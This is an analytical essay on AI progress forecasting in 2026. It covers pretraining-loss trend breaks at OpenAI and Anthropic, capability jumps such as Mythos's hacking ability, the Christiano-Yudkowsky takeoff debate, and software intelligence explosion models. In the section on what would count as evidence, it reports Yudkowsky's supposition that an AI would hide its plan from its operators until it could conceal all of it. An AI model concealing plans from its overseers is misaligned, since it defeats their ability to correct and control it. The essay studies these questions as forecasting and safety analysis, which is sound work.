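In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a family of models larger than Opus, and gave it only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The scores of Anthropic's models since then fit at least three descriptions: a single jump at Mythos, a steeper slope, or both.

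The unreleased models in METR's graph continue to pull away from the old slope after Mythos, and adding them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. This is evidence that Mythos was not just a step up in progress that otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one can argue for that interpretation using public models alone.

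The capability scores don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raises the figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that rate. The graph has few data points and very wide error bars, so it may also be consistent with a single smooth curve.

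METR's finding on compute seems to be evidence against a jump, because a larger model would normally need a sudden increase in spending. But dprkay suggests that Mythos may have been on the compute trend while the next Opus models were below it. Mythos would then look exceptional partly because Anthropic had spent less on the models around it. The Opus models have since improved faster than the Mythos ones, perhaps because Anthropic trains them on Mythos's output. If they kept improving faster for long, they would overtake Mythos.

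The possible jump is small by historical standards. On one reading of Anthropic's graph, Mythos Preview represents about six months of progress in 2.2 months, putting it just under four months ahead of trend. The step was even smaller for the industry as a whole. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's June model of the same class, scored only 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Even if Mythos Preview had matched that score in April, its lead over March's best public model would have equaled about three months of progress at the frontier's average pace.

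Hacking ability moved further ahead of trend, which fits the earlier point that a single ability can jump further than a broad average. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws came about seven months ahead of trend, although the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Seven months is about a seventeenth of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used. It was still enough for Anthropic to restrict the model, and companies that had planned their defences around the old trend had seven months less to prepare.

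A ten-year jump between models is hardly possible on these scales. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion. The successor to a model that can do a week's work would have to be able to do about twenty million years' work.

### Longer tasks and work that needs judgment

By late 2026, many of the tests had become too easy for the best models. METR's update for the last quarter of the year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore covered a wider range of work relevant to AI research. METR added much longer tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal. The rapid exponential growth in capabilities continued.

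Results were much weaker on tasks that need judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

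Horizons measured inside companies are shorter too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a delay of about a year and a half. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the gap widened. Some of the difference may arise because real work is messier than a test and the companies didn't measure it the way METR does. Still, a steep and regular trend on checkable tasks is weak evidence about the pace of progress on other work.

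Capability scores can show when progress changed and, with enough models, whether the change was a one-time jump or a new rate of improvement, but they can't identify the engineering behind it. Cleaner data, a more stable optimizer and a kernel that frees compute for a longer training run could each raise a model's score by two points. Telling them apart requires records of compute and methods, and Anthropic removed much of that information from METR's report.

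## Training-loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss is the closest published measure of accumulated engineering improvements. Faster kernels, better parallelism, steadier optimizers and cleaner text all let a company train, for the same money, a base model that predicts unseen text more accurately. Capability scores also reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

AI companies rarely publish their training loss, but OpenAI did so on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. OpenAI's loss fell slowly for about three years and then, from early 2026, several times faster. One plausible explanation is that two years of small improvements affected the loss only once a large training run worked.

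### What the loss measures and what it omits

The loss here is the average of −ln p, as in the speedrun. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the values of −ln p are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.03. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss measures prediction and not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still matches how good models seem in practice.

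A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if the predictor gave it probability p. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text. He therefore wants developers to compare their progress by loss.

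OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that models trained on much of the internet have often seen public test questions or close variants, so a higher benchmark score may partly reflect memorization.

The loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The loss also leaves out cost. A company could reach the same loss through better methods or by spending ten times as much, so Raschka would like to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training FLOPs. Engineering that only saves money, like the kernel swap in Reflection's Beam run, does not change the loss.

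### OpenAI's thirteen models

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, from 2022, about 0.91 for GPT-4, from March 2023, and below 0.8 for the best models of late 2026. A model typically gives the right token a probability of 37% at a loss of 0.99, 40% at 0.91, and 45% at 0.80. At a loss of 0.80, the same code would compress to about four-fifths of the size it had at 0.99.

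The improvement was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025 with a loss of about 0.876. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026.

METR fitted two joined straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR left out an unreleased OpenAI model with an even lower loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since widened its estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending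 on how the trend is fitted.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of the avoidable loss, which is the loss above the lowest level any model could reach. Suppose that level is 0.5 on OpenAI's code, so that a model at 0.90 has 0.40 of avoidable loss. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for transformers, a tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of this, or 0.077. The next two tenfold increases remove 0.062 and 0.050. If compute grew tenfold every year, the loss would fall by less each year.

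### A trend break of about five years

At METR's central estimate, the nine months from February to November 2026 brought a fall of

0.156 × 0.75 ≈ 0.117.

On the old trend, this would have taken

0.117 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 5.3 years.

Subtracting the nine months that passed puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. With METR's wider range, the fall equals three to seven and a half years of progress at the old rate. All these figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts required to count a jump.

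The comparison overstates the case for a discontinuity, because AI Impacts measured single steps and this fall was spread over several models. The loss kept falling at a faster rate, which makes this a trend break. If the new rate continued, OpenAI would be ten years ahead of its old trend by about October 2027, and it could get there without a large jump between any two consecutive models. A company or government that watched each release would then have some warning, which it would not get from a single jump.

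METR's method cannot rule out a jump, however, because it fits two lines that must meet at the break, and there are only a few models on the steep side. The same problem arose with Anthropic's capability scores around Mythos.

The size of the break also depends on which years count as the old trend. Most of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the comparison started with GPT-4, the old slope would be close to zero, and the fall in 2026 could equal well over ten years of progress. From 2022 to late 2026, the loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, and at that rate the fall since February equals a little over two years of progress.

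### Whether the measurement is sound

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Mowshowitz also mentions a concern about tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the change. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 960 under the new one. A model that predicts the file equally well under both has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.95. An uncorrected change could have hidden real progress in 2024 and made the old slope too flat. It would not explain why the loss fell so fast two years later, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

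A change in training data is a more serious possibility. A model that trains on more code will predict code better, even if it improves at nothing else. Because each of their models had trained on a different dataset, Patel and Han compared them on benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text. Raschka expects some of the continuing gains from pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include.

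In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three results correlated strongly, which suggests that a model that is good at predicting code is usually good at predicting other text too. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept its own mix of data steady in 2026.

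### Two years of gains in one year

If the fall is real, OpenAI may have increased its training compute faster, found better methods faster, or both. AI assistance could have contributed. The forum user dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to affect finished models, so coding agents that became useful in late 2025 could have started to lower the loss in spring 2026. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training algorithms, with AI contributing, as early as 2027. This suggests that OpenAI does not see its 2026 results as that burst.

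Another forum user, gw (2026), explains the data in *gw's Shortform* without a speedup in research. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its researchers kept finding ordinary improvements, but these had little effect on the base models it released. Around March 2026, OpenAI solved the problem and trained a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had much more computing power than its earlier runs used, and it followed Spud with several larger runs.

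The dates allow for this. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the pretraining run behind GPT-6.2 Astra or a close relative. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for a few runs if they overlapped. gw calls this account the hypothesis to beat, without claiming it is certain, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

A rough calculation shows that the backlog could have been large enough to explain the fall in loss. If the unavoidable loss is 0.5, as assumed above, going from 0.90 to 0.78 takes about 46 times as much effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the normal growth of effective training compute at more than tenfold a year. At tenfold, a 46-fold increase takes 20 months, or 29 months if the unavoidable loss is 0.6. OpenAI had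 33 months of improvements to draw on, from the two stalled years and the nine months since February. The exponent comes from tiny models trained on web text and the unavoidable loss is a guess, so the calculation shows only that a fall of this size doesn't require acceleration.

By early 2025, OpenAI could already train a base model, GPT-4.5, with a loss well below GPT-4's, at least by making it larger. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so most of the further improvement came later in 2026. If GPT-5.5 used much less compute than GPT-4.5, its result reflects two years of better methods. If it used as much, OpenAI had only repeated its earlier result by then. A plot of loss against training FLOPs would show which is true.

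gw's explanation seems more likely to me than a sevenfold acceleration in research, because the slow trend before the break was itself abnormal. It is also awkward for the argument from small gains. The averaging argument assumes that a company applies each improvement soon after finding it. At OpenAI, hundreds of improvements may have depended on one thing, a working large run, so they could build up smoothly in small experiments and still appear abruptly in finished models. Every new release bundles some gains, but usually a few months' worth. This bundle held about two years' worth, and outsiders could not have seen it coming from the loss figures, which OpenAI published only after the fall.

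If this account is right, the loss should fall more slowly than in 2026 once OpenAI has used up the backlog, though faster than in the stalled years. If it keeps falling by 0.15 a year through 2027, a backlog will no longer be enough to explain the decline.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures run from Claude 1 to its most capable internal system. Each company uses its own test data and units, so the loss levels cannot be compared, but the shapes of the curves can. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in the years before, while Anthropic's kept falling.

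This is what we would expect from gw's account, because a company that had not stalled would have no large backlog to release and so would show a smaller break. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. Some cause common to both companies, such as AI assistance or faster growth in computing power, may have added to the fall at OpenAI.

Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that this is far less than outsiders had assumed. If so, outsiders have credited chips with progress that came from better methods and data. The continuity argument relies on gains of this kind, but the disclosure doesn't show how many separate gains there were or how large each was.

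### Why capability scores did not break

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index, a similar measure, shows a trend break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's training loss. A lower loss should make a model more capable, but Kaplan used OpenAI's figures to show that loss and capability are only loosely connected.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
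| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, a gain that would take frontier models well over a year. Lorica attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

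METR offered a hypothesis to explain this in a short research note on December 5, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ in how well they use a long output, such as a chain of reasoning before the answer. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss stays almost the same, and the capability indices let models write as much as they need. METR suggests that the balance between this kind of progress and reductions in loss has shifted over time at OpenAI. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

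On this view, better use of long outputs raised OpenAI's scores while pretraining stalled, and better base models raised them in 2026. That fits nostalgebraist's separate trends for each company, in which OpenAI's scores sped up in 2024, when its loss was nearly flat, and then rose at a roughly constant rate. A company whose large pretraining runs fail can move staff and chips to reinforcement learning, and move them back later. Total progress then stays smooth because one kind of progress replaces the other, even though each is uneven. However, the straight line could also come partly from the index. dprkay suspects that such scores tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to models and developers train models in response to benchmarks.

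Ivanov's study of open-weight models gives the best estimate of how much progress happens outside pretraining. He fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from the loss of its base model and its own release date. The models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters and came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and the formula explained 90% of the variation in their scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was

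6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

If OpenAI's progress had been divided in the same way before 2026, a sevenfold speedup in the loss would have made its scores rise almost four times as fast:

0.52 + (0.48 × 7.1) ≈ 3.9.

Nobody has observed anything like that. The split between pretraining and other sources of progress was probably different at OpenAI, where almost all the progress from GPT-4o to o3 came without any change in loss. Even a large speedup in pretraining there therefore started from a small contribution. Ivanov is unsure whether his result applies to the leading closed models.

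### Mathematics at a loss of 0.76

Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced an internal model's results on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 such problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

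A smooth fall in loss may have produced abrupt results here. Reducing the loss from 0.80 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the right token only from 45% to 47%. But a long proof can fail at any step, so a small gain in reliability can greatly raise the chance of finishing one. The speed of the trend therefore matters a good deal. The loss would have taken almost two years to fall from 0.80 to 0.76 at the old rate, and it takes three months at the new rate.

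Experiments with much smaller models found similar thresholds. Du (2024) compared loss with performance on 12 datasets and found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. This level was the same for all of these tasks, regardless of the size of the model or its training data. Performance on the other tasks improved steadily from the start.

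The figure of 0.76 is weaker evidence than a controlled test would be. OpenAI identified it after the fact, from a few of its own models, and more than the loss had changed. The model had also gone through reinforcement learning, and it used, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing per result. OpenAI also published the results together, which made them look more sudden than they would have if each proof had been dated. Problems vary in difficulty, so the number solved may have risen gradually from one internal model to the next.

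A threshold is useful for forecasting only if someone knows it beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Someone who had perfectly forecast OpenAI's loss for 2026 would still not have known that the mathematical ability would appear at a loss of 0.76 rather than 0.85 or 0.60.

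## What the evidence implies for takeoff and timeline forecasts

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky both expect AI to far surpass people eventually, but they disagree about what will happen just before then. Christiano expects AI to keep improving along existing trends, because many people will be working to improve every part of it. Yudkowsky expects AI to change the world fairly little until one system crosses a threshold and quickly becomes far more powerful than any before it.

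The engineering record mostly supports Christiano's account of how existing kinds of AI improve. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of AI. It also gives little reason to expect slow progress, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring very rapid change through small steps.

### What each side predicts

Christiano's best-known prediction is that world output will double over a full four-year period before the start of the first one-year period in which it doubles. Output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even the four-year doubling would be extraordinary.

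His main reason is that people rarely leave large profits unclaimed. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone else could have profitably spent half as much on a weaker AI that could only transform it. He expects jumps mostly in areas where few people have been working. In the 2021 discussion that Christiano and colleagues published, he suggested that AlphaGo looked abrupt because DeepMind put a large team on a problem that had received little investment. He estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and expected that to reach trillions before takeoff, leaving few problems as neglected as Go had been.

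He also expects AI that helps researchers moderately to arrive before AI that transforms research. Once AI has doubled the speed of the whole field, he suggested, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Six months at twice the original pace and three months at four times the original pace would each bring a year's worth of progress. If the pattern continued, ten years' worth would arrive in just under twelve months.

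Yudkowsky denies that a system with most of a later system's technology must have much of its impact. He notes that a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, whose brain has nearly all the machinery of a human brain, though chimpanzees have had almost none of humans' effect on the world. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in the rate at which neutrons multiply determines whether the reaction dies out or explodes. Over 10,000 generations, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to almost none if each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, but grow to about 22 million if each is 1.001 times as large.

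The two outcomes eventually differ enormously, but the difference takes time to appear. After 100 generations, the two reactions would still have about 905 and 1,105 neutrons. How much warning people get therefore depends on how long a generation takes. Yudkowsky thinks AI could go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month or an hour. Astral Codex Ten finds this hard to reconcile with AI research, where coding assistants already contribute a little and could contribute more each year.

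In response to the chimpanzee example, Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so large gains in those abilities could go unrealized until a small change produced them. AI companies do aim for useful abilities, so they should find such gains early. The speedrun is a partial counterexample, since dozens of contestants overlooked their idle processors for more than two years. But they were volunteers working on a small model, and AI companies have far more people looking for inefficiencies.

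### What would count as evidence

Christiano is willing to forecast revenue, jobs or any benchmark people currently measure. A long period in which AI greatly speeds up research and the economy, without yet replacing researchers, would support his view. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if AI went from being of little use in research to outperforming all human researchers, with no useful systems in between.

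Smooth economic growth would not be evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expects output to stay on trend until the end. This is partly because he thinks regulations will delay the use of AI, and partly because he thinks an AI that could hide only 95% of a plan from its operators would wait until it could hide all of it. He and Christiano therefore make similar predictions for most of the period in which anyone could check them. They eventually bet on when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but their odds were too close for either result to give much evidence about whose view is right.

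METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance, is better evidence. If the finding is right, AI sped up research substantially before it could replace the researchers, as Christiano predicted. The finding doesn't show how long this stage will last, which matters more to Yudkowsky's argument.

*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* frames the disagreement differently, asking whether most improvement will come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems on much steeper ones. Records of faster kernels and better parallelism schemes are good evidence about existing systems. Reasoning models, with their steeper trend, are a mild example of the second possibility.

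Christiano's forecasts show that continuous progress implies little about dates. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies did not slow down. In the same interview, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he saw "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth. If superintelligence did arrive in 2027 and transformed the economy within a year or two, his prediction of a four-year doubling of world output would fail for lack of time, even if AI's abilities had improved continuously.

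### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that core learning algorithms have become less than ten times more efficient since the transformer. He takes this small gain as weak evidence that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency they can reach. If so, few small gains would remain after the first working version of a new kind of AI.

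Suppose a new kind of AI becomes dangerous only after engineers have made it 10,000 times more efficient. If efficiency quadruples every year, that would take 6.6 years. A tenfold improvement would take 1.7 years. Byrnes expects the wait to be shorter still, because he thinks the next kind of AI will need very little compute to train, so researchers could test changes much faster. He also thinks its abilities will not depend on training data, which would make years of work on better datasets unnecessary.

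His tenfold figure covers only part of what made language models useful. He lists longer contexts, better data, reinforcement learning and faster code separately, and regards several of them as very important. A new kind of AI might need its own versions of these, even if it did not need large datasets.

A small total gain also doesn't show that researchers are near a limit. We would expect a tenfold gain spread over eight years if improvements were plentiful but hard to find. The evidence would support Byrnes's view better if most of the gain had come in the first year or two and progress had then almost stopped. In the speedrun, the largest cut came after more than two years of competition, although part of it depended on a trick that would probably help frontier models much less.

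The transformer needed years of growing compute before it changed the industry. If its successor follows the same path, the new approach may overtake mature language models only gradually. Byrnes can reply that the delay came from the need for compute, which he expects to be small next time. His conclusion therefore depends much more on what the next kind of AI will be like than on the efficiency record. He says that the analogy isn't strong evidence either way, and that he has no experience training language models.

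### What smoothness adds to a timeline forecast

If progress is continuous, a forecaster can extend the trend, give a fairly narrow range of dates and expect to see the milestone approaching. Allowing for jumps mainly raises the probability the forecaster assigns to early arrival.

Suppose AI is five units of progress away from some milestone and advances by one unit a year. Without jumps, it arrives in year five and has no chance of arriving by year three. Now add jumps of two units each, which occur at random at an average rate of 0.1 a year. After three years, steady progress has covered three units, so one jump is enough to reach the milestone. The chance of at least one jump in three years is

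1 − e^(−0.1 × 3) ≈ 26%.

This assumes the jumps come on top of the old trend. But if the forecaster measured the trend over a long period, its average of one unit a year already includes past jumps. Jumps contribute 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 units a year on average, which leaves 0.8 for steady progress.

| Years from now | Chance of arrival without jumps | With jumps on top of the trend | With jumps already in the trend |
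|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.5% | less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 45% |

In the last column, the chance of arrival by year three falls to 4%, because AI then needs two jumps, and the chance that the milestone comes after year five is 61%. The possibility of jumps therefore shortens a forecast if they add to the trend, but only widens it if the trend already includes them. Amodei guesses that companies occasionally find tenfold savings as part of the normal rate of progress, so the last column fits his guess better. A new kind of AI, unlike anything in the record, would be closer to the column before it.

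A trend break can bring the date forward just as far without any jump. If the pace of progress doubles after the first year, AI advances one unit in year one and two units in each of the next two years, reaching the milestone in year three. Recent AI progress resembles this case more than a single large jump.

The lack of large jumps in AI progress in 2025 was poor evidence that the slope of the trend would stay the same. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He had thought much faster progress was plausible that year, and its absence made him expect full automation of AI research somewhat later. He concluded that full automation before 2028 would, in most scenarios, require a fairly large breakthrough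 that broke the trend. By November 2026, the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), and several forecasters considered automation in 2027 likely.

### AI research with a fixed supply of chips

The trend break that worries forecasters most is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves the methods used to build AI, the better AI improves them faster, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that this feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

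Many models of the explosion depend on a number called r. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes the usual way to estimate it in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026):

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

If r is 1.5, each doubling of research inputs brings one and a half doublings of efficiency. In a simple version of the model, AI does all the research, so doubling its efficiency doubles the amount of research that the same chips can do. But improvements also get harder to find, and the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Each doubling therefore takes

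2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, this number is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 32 months | 11.6 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 | about 2 weeks | 17.5 months |

When r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, so no single doubling stands out. Yet efficiency rises 1,024-fold in less than a year and a half. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but still dangerous to ski down.

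Davidson's earlier model, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, also had AI improving without a sudden leap. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He put the chance at about 10% for less than three months, 25% for less than a year and 50% for less than three years, and warned that these numbers were not robust.

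Without new chips, small systems-engineering gains cannot sustain such an explosion for long. Even the 40-fold ceiling for a cluster at 40% utilization allows only a little over five doublings, so most of the explosion would have to come from better learning methods and data.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that returns to research will last long enough and argues that the case for rapid self-improvement depends on growth assumptions without enough support. Compute could also limit self-improvement, because a million AI researchers might produce far more ideas than the available chips could test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this limit one of the strongest objections.

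METR's assessment only partly changed Davidson's view of this objection. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI does more research work, this work increases total research effort, and that effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. At the second stage, research has already sped up about twofold without faster growth in compute. He says this rules out the view that a compute shortage would prevent any large speedup. A shortage could still matter later. At the third stage, he thinks the same research effort improves AI slightly more than he had thought.

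Davidson therefore made a strong update towards earlier automation of AI research but only a moderate one towards an explosion afterwards. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster. In his revised post, he makes the strong update conditional on taking METR's report at face value.

### Improvements that depend on growing compute

Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past improvements became more valuable as training runs grew, which complicates the estimate of r. In an explosion with fixed chips, training runs would grow little, so new methods would not gain value in this way. Forethought uses an earlier version of their results to compare the two situations. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold when measured at the growing compute of each year's leading models, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Efficiency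 doubled about every seven months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Even at constant compute, most of the improvement came from the switch to the transformer.

The same finding could also make an explosion more likely. Larger training runs may make possible improvements that researchers could not find, or had no reason to use, at smaller scales. An explosion that began with runs of 10³² FLOPs might therefore draw on many methods that would be unavailable at 10²⁷. On this view, the past rate of discovery is a poor guide to the future rate, which could be higher or lower, and Forethought leaves the overall effect uncertain.

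Davidson argues that scale-dependence lowers r, but probably not by much, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. If compute grows fourfold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 15-fold in five years but only about 14% in three months. A company that compares its methods with those of three months ago is also using transformers in both cases, so it doesn't count the transformer's growing advantage as new progress.

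He illustrates the remaining error with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the new model, so the company calculates a gain of 3.3x. To remove the effect of larger training runs, it should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x.

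On a log scale, the corrected gain is 76% of the original. This lowers an initial estimate of r from 1.5 to 1.14, where progress still accelerates, or from 1.2 to 0.91, where progress slows down. Even a modest correction can therefore matter when r is close to 1. More frequent measurements would make the correction smaller, but Davidson is guessing how companies calculate their gains. He asks them to publish the comparison at fixed compute.

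Frequent measurement also cannot show whether researchers would keep finding improvements if compute stopped growing. Recent improvements may have been easy to find partly because larger training runs kept revealing new ones. Davidson acknowledges this possibility in his response to METR, though he counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as evidence against it. Companies could test it by giving one research team a fixed amount of compute for a year and recording whether its rate of discovery falls. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are now the best way to make progress because experts disagree so widely.

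### How forecasting models handle jumps and trend breaks

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains one of the most detailed public forecasting models. One of its main milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute this milestone requires and when companies will have it, accounting for the speedup from AI that helps with research.

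The original version used METR's time horizon to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this method has huge weaknesses, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They track the speedup minus one, so no speedup counts as zero. On this measure, going from a 1.2x to a 5x speedup is a 20-fold increase, from 0.2 to 4, or a little over four doublings.

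In the model, progress follows smooth curves, though these can steepen. The forecasters allow for surprises mainly by running the model with many settings, and they also adjust the results by judgment. One of them explained in a forum discussion that the uncertainty about the current doubling time covers the possibility of a temporary speedup. That uncertainty can represent a steeper or flatter slope, but it is less suited to representing a rare invention that moves AI two years ahead at once.

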